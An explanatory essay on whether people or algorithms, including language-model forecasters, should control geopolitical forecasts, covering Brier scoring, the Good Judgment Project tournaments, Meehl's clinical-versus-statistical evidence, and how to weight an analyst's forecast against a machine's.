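# Human and algorithmic control of geopolitical forecasting

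## Who controls a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Geopolitical forecasting is the practice of assigning probabilities to future political events, such as a war, a coup, a round of sanctions or the fall of a government. Governments want these probabilities because much of foreign policy rests on guesses about what other states will do. They have mostly got them from people, especially intelligence analysts, who now compete with algorithms. Statisticians fit models to records of past conflicts and prices, and a handful of startups sell systems that use the language models behind products such as ChatGPT to research a question and return a probability. Whether people should keep control of the forecasts depends partly on whether people or algorithms are more accurate, and partly on what "control" means, since the word covers several powers that different parties can hold.

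Good Judgment Open is a website where members of the public enter probabilities and receive scores. In *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2018), it asked whether China's forces would have a deadly clash with another country's in the South or East China Sea before 1 January 2020. The question ran under the name of the CNN programme Fareed Zakaria GPS. It stayed open for a little over a year, and the site then closed it as "No".

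Whoever writes a question has some control over the forecast, because the wording determines what counts. In this question, a single death on either side was enough for a "Yes", and militia and police counted as well as navies. The site's later question about Taiwan and China, *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2024), required two deaths across both sides. Rules can also change after people have answered. On a similar question for 2018, Good Judgment Open announced on 31 January that a clash between China and Taiwan would count, so anyone who had assumed otherwise had forecast a narrower event. People have usually written the questions, but Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting startup Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced AI systems write their own and then assign probabilities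 to the possible outcomes.

The next step is to assign a probability. On the 2018 version, 3,430 people entered 4,881 forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 10%. They averaged fewer than one and a half forecasts each, so most never revised theirs. A single analyst, a statistical model or an AI forecaster could have supplied the probability instead.

The person or model that produces a forecast does not necessarily decide what is issued. An agency head may replace a model's 10% with 25%, which is an override, or a formula may alter people's forecasts. At the Good Judgment Project, the academic team the website is named after, volunteers supplied the probabilities, and an algorithm routinely combined and adjusted them to produce the team's official forecast. Many of the best-known "human" forecasts in this field were therefore made by people and then adjusted by an algorithm.

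The last power over a forecast is deciding how to act on it, and a good estimate can be wasted at this stage. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs, who controlled the estimate, put the chance of success at roughly 30%. But they didn't give the number to Kennedy, who controlled the decision. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

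### The kinds of algorithm

"Algorithm" is a loose word in this literature, and four rather different things go by it.

Aggregation rules combine several existing forecasts into one by a fixed formula. The simplest formulas are the mean and the median. The Good Judgment Project's most successful rule turned each probability into odds, took the geometric mean of the odds, and raised the result to a power that the team estimated from data. An exponent above 1 pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. If everyone says 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. An exponent of 2 gives odds of 5.44, or 84%, and an exponent of about 2.6 gives 90%. The rule also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records.

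Extremizing an average forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%, can make it more confident than any of the individual forecasts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes sense when forecasters have different information. If two analysts each reach 70% from separate and reliable evidence, together they have more evidence than either has alone, and a plain average ignores that. If they have read the same reports, the second 70% adds nothing and there is no reason to extremize. The project's data fit this account. Large crowds of people working alone needed heavy extremizing, ordinary teams needed less, and elite teams whose members shared everything needed none.

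A time-series model forecasts a quantity from its past values. One common type is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predicts the next value from recent values or changes and from its own recent errors. Such models suit questions like the price of petrol in Nairobi next month, but they are much less useful for forecasting a deadly clash at sea, where the series would be nearly all zeros. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 280 publications in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* and concluded that neither people nor quantitative methods are better everywhere. Which does better depends, among other things, on the amount and quality of the data.

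Other models learn from counts of conflict events. Hegre (2025) and co-authors describe a prediction challenge in which research teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving states, both for whole countries and for the cells of a geographic grid. The teams also had to state how uncertain each forecast was. The death counts came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which codes reports of organised violence. To answer the South China Sea question with such forecasts, someone still has to convert an expected number of deaths per country per month into the chance of at least one death among particular forces in particular waters.

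An AI forecaster takes the question in ordinary language. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it is usually a general-purpose model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process and controls when it hands part of the work to copies of itself. The blog asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with reasons. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with another startup, Preseen, recounts that its system read election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files for a contest question about Ethiopia. Unlike the statistical models, these systems don't need a long table of past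 cases, because they read much the same news and documents as an analyst would.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. If the outcome *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast *p* scores (*p* − *x*)². Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

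| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A forecast of 90% scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 70% when the event happens and 0.32 worse when it doesn't, so 90% is the better forecast only if such events happen more than 80% of the time. Exaggerating therefore worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better, but saying 90% raises the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when honest reporting gives the best expected score, and the Brier score is proper.

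The score comes in two versions, which makes studies harder to compare. The original formula adds the squared gaps for "Yes" and "No", which doubles every figure in the table and gives a scale from 0 to 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses that version, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Specialists sometimes mix the two up. The 2019 chapter with the Bay of Pigs story gives the two-part formula for a 60% forecast but reports a score of 0.16, which is half of what the formula yields. Scores below are on the 0 to 1 scale, halved where necessary.

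A single score is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy when the event is unlikely. The crowd's 10% forecast for 2018 scored 0.01. Good Judgment Open (2022) put a similar question to a workshop for the year to December 2023, and the final forecast of 1.77% scored 0.0003. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get, but the first forecast was more than five times as high as the second, and two peaceful years can't show which was closer to the true risk.

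Assessing a forecaster requires many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they rated at 10% should have happened. Forecasters who are equally well calibrated can still differ in accuracy. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time with someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.16, roughly the middle of the field in the tournaments studied, and the second scores about 0.07, close to the best (lower is better). The second forecaster is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination or resolution.

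Forecasters commonly start by asking how often an event has happened in past cases they consider comparable. Those cases are the reference class, and the event's frequency among them is the base rate. Good Judgment Open's versions of the China question form a small reference class. Those for 2018 and 2019, the workshop's, and one that closed in April 2021 all ended in "No", so the base rate is zero out of four, but that doesn't mean the probability is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for short records, adds one imaginary "Yes" and one imaginary "No" to give one in six, which is probably too high. The estimate also depends on which class the forecaster chooses, and widening it to every naval standoff since 1945 would give a different number. For some questions it's hard to find a reference class. Mellers and her co-authors (2023) mention Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine,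 for which the obvious precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis, a single case from 1962 in quite different circumstances.

### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Much of what researchers know about human skill at such questions comes from one programme. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university-based teams to compete at geopolitical forecasting from 2011 to 2015. The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from clashes in the South China Sea to bond yields, and most were about events more than a month but less than a year away. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which avoids the problem with near-certain events described above. Teams could use any method they liked. IARPA averaged Brier scores over days as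 well as questions, so teams scored better if they were right early.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers through channels such as professional societies and science blogs, and paid them a flat sum regardless of accuracy. It also randomly assigned them to different working conditions, so its results can provide evidence about causes.

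Some volunteers took a training module of an hour or less on considering several reference classes, averaging multiple estimates, and watching for overconfidence. Each year, they were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters. Others worked in online teams where they could share news and argue, and those teams beat people working alone in all four years.

After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, a name for the top 2% of forecasters in a tournament year that people now also use for others with a similar record. In the 2014 paper's table of second-year scores, superforecasters averaged 0.125 in the first week of questions that were open for at least a month. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 in that week and improved only to 0.13 in the last week before a question closed. The elite group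 didn't slip back towards the average, as it should have if its first-year success had been luck. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 70% of the top group kept their place from one year to the next, far more than would have done so by chance.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the sources of the project's advantage. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and giving them teams or prediction markets to work in each produced a gain of roughly 10%. Better statistical aggregation produced a gain of 35% over a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The largest single gain came from a formula, although the tournament looks like a contest of human judgement. The project's best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group by 60%, and were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily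 forecasts.

The project's victory shows that some people, and some ways of organising them, produce better forecasts than others. It does not show how those people would have done against a good model, because the tournaments did not compare people with models and the project had no statistical forecasts available for most of the questions.

### The dispute

In 2023 Mellers and Tetlock, with John McCoy and Louise Lu, doubted that people would give up control of forecasting to algorithms any time soon and added, "nor do we think they should", though they expected forecasts to improve greatly with algorithms as aids. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs contests for people and machines, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. On 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan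 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

A result like that bears on who should produce the probability. The 2023 claim was broader, because control also includes choosing the question, having the right to overrule the forecast, and making the final decision. The two questions are therefore whether people should let a machine produce the probability once it is better at it, and whether they should also give it any of the other powers.

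## Arguments for and against human control

Long before the first geopolitical forecasting tournament, psychologists argued about whether an expert or a formula should predict how a patient, student or prisoner would behave. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and writers on the current dispute still start from it.

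### Meehl's contest

Meehl defined clinical prediction as a forecast that a specialist makes informally, in their head, from the facts of a case. Statistical or "actuarial" prediction applies a fixed rule based on how often the outcome followed similar facts in the past. Mellers and colleagues report that Meehl thought a fair comparison should give both methods access to the same data and test the formula on new cases, because a formula can fit chance patterns in the sample used to build it and look more accurate than it is. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) adds that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones.

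In several of the studies Meehl found, the clinicians had more information than the statistical rules used. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of extracts from the book, describes one such study of 162 new students at Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation that predicted first-term grades. Counsellors had the same two numbers along with other test results, an eight-page form and an interview, but their predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy from the equation's.

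An Illinois study of 1,000 parole cases had a less clear result. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many favoured the prisoner. When the count predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, so Meehl thought it safe to favour the count.

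He had 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. He also knew little about the clinicians' skill, and some studies broke the second rule by testing a formula on the cases used to derive it. However, eight of the studies with several variables used weights set by judgement or other crude means, so the formulas weren't at their best either.

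The pattern held as studies accumulated. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his book that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. Mellers and her co-authors give the formulas' average advantage as *d* = 0.12, or 0.12 standard deviations, which is modest given that researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

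People seem to be better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them. In one of Meehl's studies, skilled judges read records of first interviews and rated each case on several factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with later progress in cases that had not been used to build it. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the records, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. Findings like this led several scholars to propose that people should choose the variables and let a model combine them.

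Recht has a more general explanation, which is that the scoring decides the winner almost in advance. Suppose a thousand prisoners have identical records, as far as the available data go, and a fraction *q* of them reoffend. A forecaster who gives each of them the probability *p* gets an average Brier score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, so the best forecast is *p* = *q*, the group's own rate. If 30% reoffend, forecasting 30% for everyone scores 0.21 and forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Agreeing to judge forecasts by their average score guarantees that the best forecast is a statistic, which is why Recht calls the game rigged.

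That proves less about politics than it may seem. The ideal forecast is the group's rate, but somebody still has to estimate that rate, and the estimate is only useful if the future resembles the past. Estimating the rate is easy with a thousand parolees, but the group of civil wars that match Syria's on every relevant point may have only one member.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a case where a human forecasts better than a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows this will lower the forecast to nearly zero, whereas an actuarial table that doesn't include broken legs will still give 90%. Such cases seem common in geopolitics. For example, a model fitted to past coups might have no variable for the news that a president flew abroad last night for emergency surgery.

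Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot facts of this kind, but he argued that their exceptions also form a class. When a clinician says "this one is different", somebody can count how often the clinician was right on the earlier occasions when they said so.

The Brier score gives an exact standard for when to change the forecast. Suppose the clinician changes 90% to 5% whenever Glotz seems to have a good reason to stay at home. The change improves the average score only if Glotz goes to the cinema on fewer than 47.5% of those Fridays, the midpoint of the two forecasts. He normally stays at home 10% of the time, so he would have to stay at home more than five times as often on the Fridays the clinician picks. A smaller change is easier to justify, since going from 90% to 70% improves the score if he attends on fewer than 80% of them.

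People see too many "broken legs", or reasons to treat a case as special. A real broken leg is rare, easy to verify and decisive, unlike most of the reasons people find. Meehl's book describes a study of fourteen counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by margins too small to be significant. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the evidence for this was borderline. Having the equation did help the weak predictors among them, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

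An analyst has, if anything, more opportunity to make this mistake, because every crisis comes with many vivid details that no previous crisis had. An agency can address this by recording the algorithm's original forecast beside each override and scoring both. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the exceptions its experts identify are real.

The broken leg in Meehl's example was an exception only because the formula had no way to include it. An AI forecaster that reads the news can take account of a president's surgery as soon as a newspaper reports it. People keep an advantage when they know facts that the system lacks, such as a classified intercept or something an ambassador noticed at dinner. Meehl's first rule was that both sides must use the same data, so his results don't show how much this advantage is worth. An agency could also reduce the advantage by giving the system the intercept,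 if its security rules allowed.

### The case for people in geopolitics

Mellers and colleagues accept Meehl's findings for psychiatry but deny that they apply to geopolitics. Psychiatrists have blood tests, brain scans and work histories from thousands of patients, and a statistician can fit a regression to these data. Intelligence analysts have some data, but rarely the data they want. Mellers and colleagues give several reasons for this in their 2023 article, some of which support human control more strongly than others.

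The most basic objection to algorithmic forecasting is that history happens only once, so nobody can observe thousands of Syrian civil wars and count how many spilled over into Lebanon. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued similarly in 1942 that a delinquent from a group with an 80% reoffending rate does not himself have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life determine whether he does. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor has nothing to learn from past patients either. The objection applies to human analysts too, since they also see history happen only once, and most of them remember less of it than a database holds.

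Hill's reply does not fully refute the premise. A regression needs many cases to estimate its weights, and a person can use knowledge from outside the table, such as how frightened leaders tend to behave. But these limits apply only to algorithms that fit weights to a table of cases. Burgess's parole count had no weights to estimate, and a language model is trained on a great deal of history and political commentary that was never put into a table. Unique events can also be predictable, since the best forecasters in the 2011 to 2015 tournaments stayed near the top from year to year on questions that had little in common.

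A related premise is that reference classes are hard to find, because civil wars are fewer and more varied than patients with the same disease. That's true, but it is a problem for any forecaster, including an analyst who thinks "this is another Munich" and so uses a reference class of one. A fixed procedure seems to help. Zellner and colleagues describe a five-step method by Green and Armstrong in which experts supply analogies and rate how closely each resembles the case at hand, while the procedure limits how they use them. In a small set of eight conflicts, the method raised the accuracy of predicted decisions from 32% to 46%.

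AI forecasters can search for reference classes much faster than people. Telling the Future (2026) is by a forecaster who has a stake in the matter through his work with Preseen. He reports that such a system does in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He used to think that judgement which resists quantification was central to forecasting, but now suspects that people often rely on it because explicit analysis would take them too long. If he is right, part of what looks like a distinctive human skill is a way of coping with limited time. Faster searching doesn't settle which reference class is right, though. If a system returns twelve base rates between 1% and 20%, the forecast still depends on a judgement about how to weight them.

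Mellers and her co-authors also say that the evidence is hard to quantify and the outcomes are hard to classify. Quantifying the evidence was a serious obstacle when someone had to turn a speech or a troop movement into a number before a model could use it. AI forecasters can process the text of the speech, so this part of the case has weakened considerably since 2023. Outcomes are still hard to classify. In 2023, people were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities, and no forecaster can be scored meaningfully on such a question until somebody decides. This is a reason for people to stay involved in writing and resolving the questions, but it doesn't affect who should supply the probability.

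Policy also depends on counterfactuals. An official who asks whether sanctions worked has to imagine what would have happened without them, and according to the 2023 article, policymakers rely on their favourite causal theories to do so. Similarly, a government may ask for the probability of war if it sends weapons and the probability if it doesn't, but it will see only one of the two outcomes, so the other forecast can't be scored. A record on ordinary questions therefore can't establish that a person's or a machine's counterfactuals are any good. Nobody has shown much skill at counterfactual forecasting, which is some reason to ask for several opinions but doesn't justify presuming in favour of the human one.

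The last premise is that the stakes are high. A missed war or bioterrorist attack can kill a great many people, and such events are so rare that there is little data to build a model on. High stakes alone are an argument for using whichever method is more accurate, but combined with Recht's point about averages, they become an argument for caution about machines. Suppose a model forecasts a thousand questions and gives 1% to a war that then breaks out. That forecast scores 0.98, nearly the worst possible, but it worsens the model's average by only about 0.001. The model could make up for that with better forecasts about elections and oil prices. Mellers and her co-authors warn of something similar with extremizing, which can be very harmful where the historical record is deceptively calm and a few enormous events cause most of the damage.

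A good average score can hide a catastrophic miss by a human forecaster as well as by an algorithm. The high stakes therefore justify asking for separate evidence about forecasts of rare disasters, but they don't show that a person would have predicted a war that an algorithm missed. Such evidence is hard to get for either, because even after the fact it is seldom possible to tell a good forecast of a rare event from a bad one.

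The premises about scarce data, reference classes and unquantified evidence are all reasons to expect people to be more accurate than machines. Those reasons would no longer hold if machines proved more accurate on the questions that governments ask. The difficulties with counterfactuals and rare disasters would remain, because people can't check those forecasts with ordinary scoring.

### Noise

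The 2023 article also reports a finding that fits poorly with its view of control. The Good Judgment Project's researchers wanted to know why training, teams and elite groups had made its volunteers more accurate. They used a model that divides forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as always rating wars too likely. Noise is variation unrelated to what will happen, as when a forecaster gives 20% in the morning and 40% in the afternoon without having learned anything. Lack of information means missing signals that do bear on the event.

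The researchers expected training to reduce bias, and elite teams to reduce both bias and noise and find more information. But more than half of the gain from all three measures came from less noise. When the researchers applied the same model to plain averaging, nearly all of averaging's advantage over a typical individual also came from less noise.

Recht's formula shows why scatter makes forecasts score worse. A forecast that misses the group's rate worsens the expected score by (*p* − *q*)², whether it is too high or too low. Unbiased forecasts that scatter around the right rate with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points therefore worsen the score by about 0.02 on average, about a sixth of what superforecasters scored in the first week of a question.

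Algorithms are well suited to avoiding this loss. A regression always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and Mellers and her co-authors note that algorithms are immune to social and organisational pressure. AI forecasters are less consistent, since the same system may give different probabilities on two runs, but averaging ten runs reduces this variation and costs little.

Still, the finding came from comparing people with other people, so it can't show that a machine would have beaten them. A perfectly consistent model can be less accurate than a noisy analyst who has better information. People can also remove much of their own noise by averaging their forecasts, as the project did. But the finding does undermine the view that good forecasters succeed mainly because they understand a situation more deeply than others do. Much of the measurable improvement came from being less erratic,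 which is the part of the job easiest to automate.

### Arguments that do not depend on accuracy

Meehl dismissed moral objections to formulas. In a 1986 follow-up, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* also excerpts, he attributed his colleagues' resistance to ignorance of the evidence, fear for their jobs, professional self-image and a feeling that equations treat people as things. He wrote that predicting by a worse and more expensive method because it felt warmer was "a shabby excuse indeed". That is a fair answer to someone who only dislikes computers, but it assumes that a forecast's only purpose is to be accurate and cheap. Several arguments for human control depend on forecasts having other purposes.

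One argument for human control is about responsibility. A minister can question an analyst about a failed forecast and dismiss one who was careless, but can't punish a machine. The usual reply is that an official can sign for a machine's forecast, as an engineer signs for a computer's calculations. This works if the official has the time and knowledge to reject the forecast, but the signature is a formality if five hundred forecasts arrive every morning. Accountability can also make forecasts less accurate. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited by Zellner and colleagues, found that holding people accountable for their predictions can amplify some biases. An analyst who expects blame for a missed attack but none for a false alarm has a reason to inflate every probability. The argument from responsibility would still apply if machines were more accurate, but it concerns who issues the forecast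 and who acts on it, so a machine could still produce the number.

The right to contest a judgement similarly applies to both human and algorithmic forecasts. A bank that faces sanctions because a forecast linked it to a future war would want to see the reasoning and dispute it. Critics of the algorithms that American courts use to predict reoffending have complained that they are opaque, and Recht argues that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the averages leave out. But human judgement isn't transparent either. Recht defines clinical rules as those that clinicians can't cleanly explain, and a prisoner could have challenged Burgess's list of 21 factors more easily than a psychiatrist's impression. AI forecasters do write out reasons, though these may not be what produced the number. The right to contest is therefore an argument for forecasts that somebody can inspect and reverse.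 This holds however accurate the machine is, because a forecaster with a good average can still be wrong about a particular bank.

An adversary may also learn to manipulate a model that it knows a government relies on. If the model uses news reports, a rival can plant reassuring stories. If it is a commercial product, the rival can buy access and test many versions of a cover story until one lowers the forecast, which it can't do with a foreign ministry's analysts. People are easy to deceive in other ways. In 1973 Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before attacking Israel, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise. A model trained on the earlier exercises would probably have made the same mistake. A government can reduce the danger by keeping its system secret or using several. High scores in public tournaments are little evidence that a system can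 withstand deception, since nobody there is trying to fool the forecaster. A more accurate system would also be a more attractive target, because more governments would trust it.

If those governments all trust the same system, they will also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten ministries have forecasters with equally large errors. If the errors are independent, averaging the ten forecasts cuts the variance of the error to a tenth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 82% of the variance remains. People share errors too, because they read the same reports and defer to the same colleagues. Mellers and colleagues describe a choice between two pairs of forecasters on the war in Ukraine. The first pair has excellent records, and both members believe that military strength keeps the peace. The second pair has weaker records, but one member thinks instead that wars result from each side exaggerating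 the other's hostility. Mellers and colleagues leave open which pair to prefer. A government choosing between one excellent AI system and a mixture of lesser forecasters faces a similar problem, and the case for the mixture weakens as the excellent system improves. This is an argument for variety, which several different AI systems might provide as well as people would.

Loss of skill, by contrast, gets worse as machines improve. Recht, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, warns that people who routinely defer to mechanical rules lose expertise and become complacent. A better machine makes fewer errors, so people get less practice at catching them. This matters because statistical rules become less accurate over time and need replacing. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but Recht says medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within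 years. A ministry with no forecasters of its own might not notice that its system had also stopped working well. It could preserve some skill by having analysts record their own probability before they see the machine's. This takes time, and is worthwhile only if the analysts would recognise a failure.

### From a probability to a decision

Most of the arguments for human control that would still hold if machines forecast more accurately than people are about issuing a forecast or acting on it. Deciding how to act is a separate step from estimating a probability. Suppose a government fears an attack on one of its embassies. Precautions cost 2 units, an attack on an unprepared embassy costs 100, and the precautions would prevent all of the damage. If the probability of an attack is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p*, so the government should take the precautions when 100*p*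 is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 2%.

| Forecast | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of precautions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| 3% | 3 | 2 | Act |

The two forecasts lead to opposite actions although they are only two percentage points apart. If no attack comes, their Brier scores differ by 0.0008, too little for one case to show which was better. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%, the disagreement is much larger, but the government should take precautions either way. Accuracy matters most near the threshold for action, which the Brier score doesn't take into account.

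The threshold depends on numbers that somebody has to set. If the government counts deaths among local staff as heavily as deaths among its own diplomats, the loss might rise from 100 to 200, and the threshold falls to 1%. If the precautions include closing the visa office and stranding people who need to leave the country, their drawbacks might count for 5 instead of 2, and the threshold rises to 5%, which the 3% forecast doesn't reach. If the precautions would prevent only half of the damage, acting saves 50 instead of 100, and the threshold is 4%. How much damage the precautions would prevent is a factual question, which a machine could help to answer. How to weigh the lives of local staff against those of diplomats, or safety against the needs of people waiting for visas, is a value judgement, and a good forecasting record doesn't make a forecaster an authority on it.

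A government can make that judgement without noticing. If it programs a system to raise the alert whenever the probability passes 2%, it has fixed how harmful a false alarm is assumed to be relative to a missed event. The system then applies that assumption to every future case, even when it is obviously wrong, and the person who chose the 2% continues to determine when alerts are raised, perhaps years after leaving the job.

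Separating the forecast from the decision also protects the forecast. An official who already wants to close the embassy needs only to raise the estimate from 1% to 3%, and hardly anyone could prove that the change was wrong. This is harder to do when a machine produces the estimate and the original stays on file. The official would have to argue openly that the deaths should count for more than the 2% threshold implies, and making that argument is part of an official's job.

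## When a less accurate forecaster still improves the result

An agency that has a machine's forecast and an analyst's forecast of the same event can mix the two instead of choosing one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, distinguish two benefits that a second forecast might offer. "Replacement advantage" is the improvement in the Brier score from using the second forecast instead of the first. "Combination value" is the largest improvement that any mixture of the two could give. Replacement advantage can be negative while combination value is positive, so an analyst's forecast may deserve some weight even when it is less accurate than the machine's.

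### The best weight

Call the existing forecast *g*, the second forecast *f* and the outcome *y* (1 or 0). The existing forecast's error is *e* = *g* − *y*, and the disagreement between the two forecasters is *d* = *f* − *g*. A mixture that gives the second forecaster a weight of *w* is *g* + *wd*, and its error is *e* + *wd*. Writing E[ ] for the average over many questions, the mixture's Brier score is

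E[(*e* + *wd*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2*w*E[*de*] + *w*²E[*d*²].

The first term on the right is the score of the existing forecast alone. The whole expression is a parabola in *w*, and it is lowest where its slope, 2E[*de*] + 2*w*E[*d*²], is zero. That gives

best weight = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²], and gain = E[*de*]² / E[*d*²].

The important quantity is E[*de*], which is negative when the second forecaster tends to go lower where the first was too high and higher where the first was too low. If it is zero, the disagreements are unrelated to the first forecaster's mistakes, and the best weight on the second forecaster is zero, no matter how often the two disagree.

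Suppose a machine has a Brier score of 0.10 and an analyst typically differs from it by about 20 percentage points, so E[*d*²] is 0.04. Suppose also that E[*de*] is −0.01. The best weight on the analyst is then 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25.

| Weight on the analyst | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 (machine alone) | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0975 |
| 0.50 (plain average) | 0.1000 |
| 0.75 | 0.1075 |
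| 1 (analyst alone) | 0.1200 |

The analyst is clearly less accurate than the machine, but giving the analyst's forecast a quarter of the weight improves the result. If the analyst overrides the machine on every question, the score rises to 0.12, a loss eight times as large as the gain from combining the two forecasts. The analyst should therefore contribute to the forecast but not overrule the machine by default.

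Because a parabola is symmetrical, any weight below twice the best one improves the forecast, and any larger weight makes it worse. So a plain average improves on the machine only if the best weight on the analyst is above a quarter, and a full override only if it is above a half. The second condition generalizes the midpoint rule for Professor Glotz's broken leg, because the best weight on the clinician reaches a half at the midpoint.

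The agency doesn't need to know the weight precisely. Missing it by 0.1 worsens the result by 0.1² × 0.04, or 0.0004, so a weight of 15% or 35% would still give 0.0979.

Mellers and her co-authors describe a similar method for crowds, which recalculates the crowd's forecast without each member in turn and measures how much accuracy is lost. It gives more weight to people whose absence makes the forecast worse and drops everyone whose contribution isn't positive. They report that this works remarkably well. It also judges people by the right standard, since a forecaster with a mediocre score who is wrong on different questions from everyone else can help the crowd more than a good forecaster who agrees with it.

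### How accuracy and overlap set the weight

*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021), a theoretical paper with no forecasting data, works out how to weight a person's and an algorithm's estimates of the same number. If their errors are independent, each should get a weight in proportion to its accuracy, defined as one divided by its squared error. An algorithm three times as accurate as the person therefore gets three quarters of the weight. Once the algorithm is that much more accurate, a plain average of the two is no longer better than the algorithm alone.

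On yes/no questions, this rule applies only to the part of the Brier score that skill can change. Some error is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on a fair coin toss. In the example above, suppose that a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would still score 0.09. The machine's score of 0.10 then includes 0.01 of avoidable error, and the analyst's 0.12 includes 0.03, three times as much even though the total scores are close. If these avoidable errors are independent, the analyst's best weight is a quarter, and a plain average does no better than the machine alone, as in the table.

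Independent errors are a generous assumption. Hong and colleagues expect algorithms to become more accurate as they get more data, and also to take in more of what people used to know that algorithms didn't. People's errors and the algorithm's errors would then become more alike. They illustrate this with a person whose squared error stays at 6:

| Algorithm's squared error | Covariance of the two errors | Best weight on the person | Reduction in the algorithm's error |
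|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30% | 23% |
| 1 | −1 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5% | 1% |

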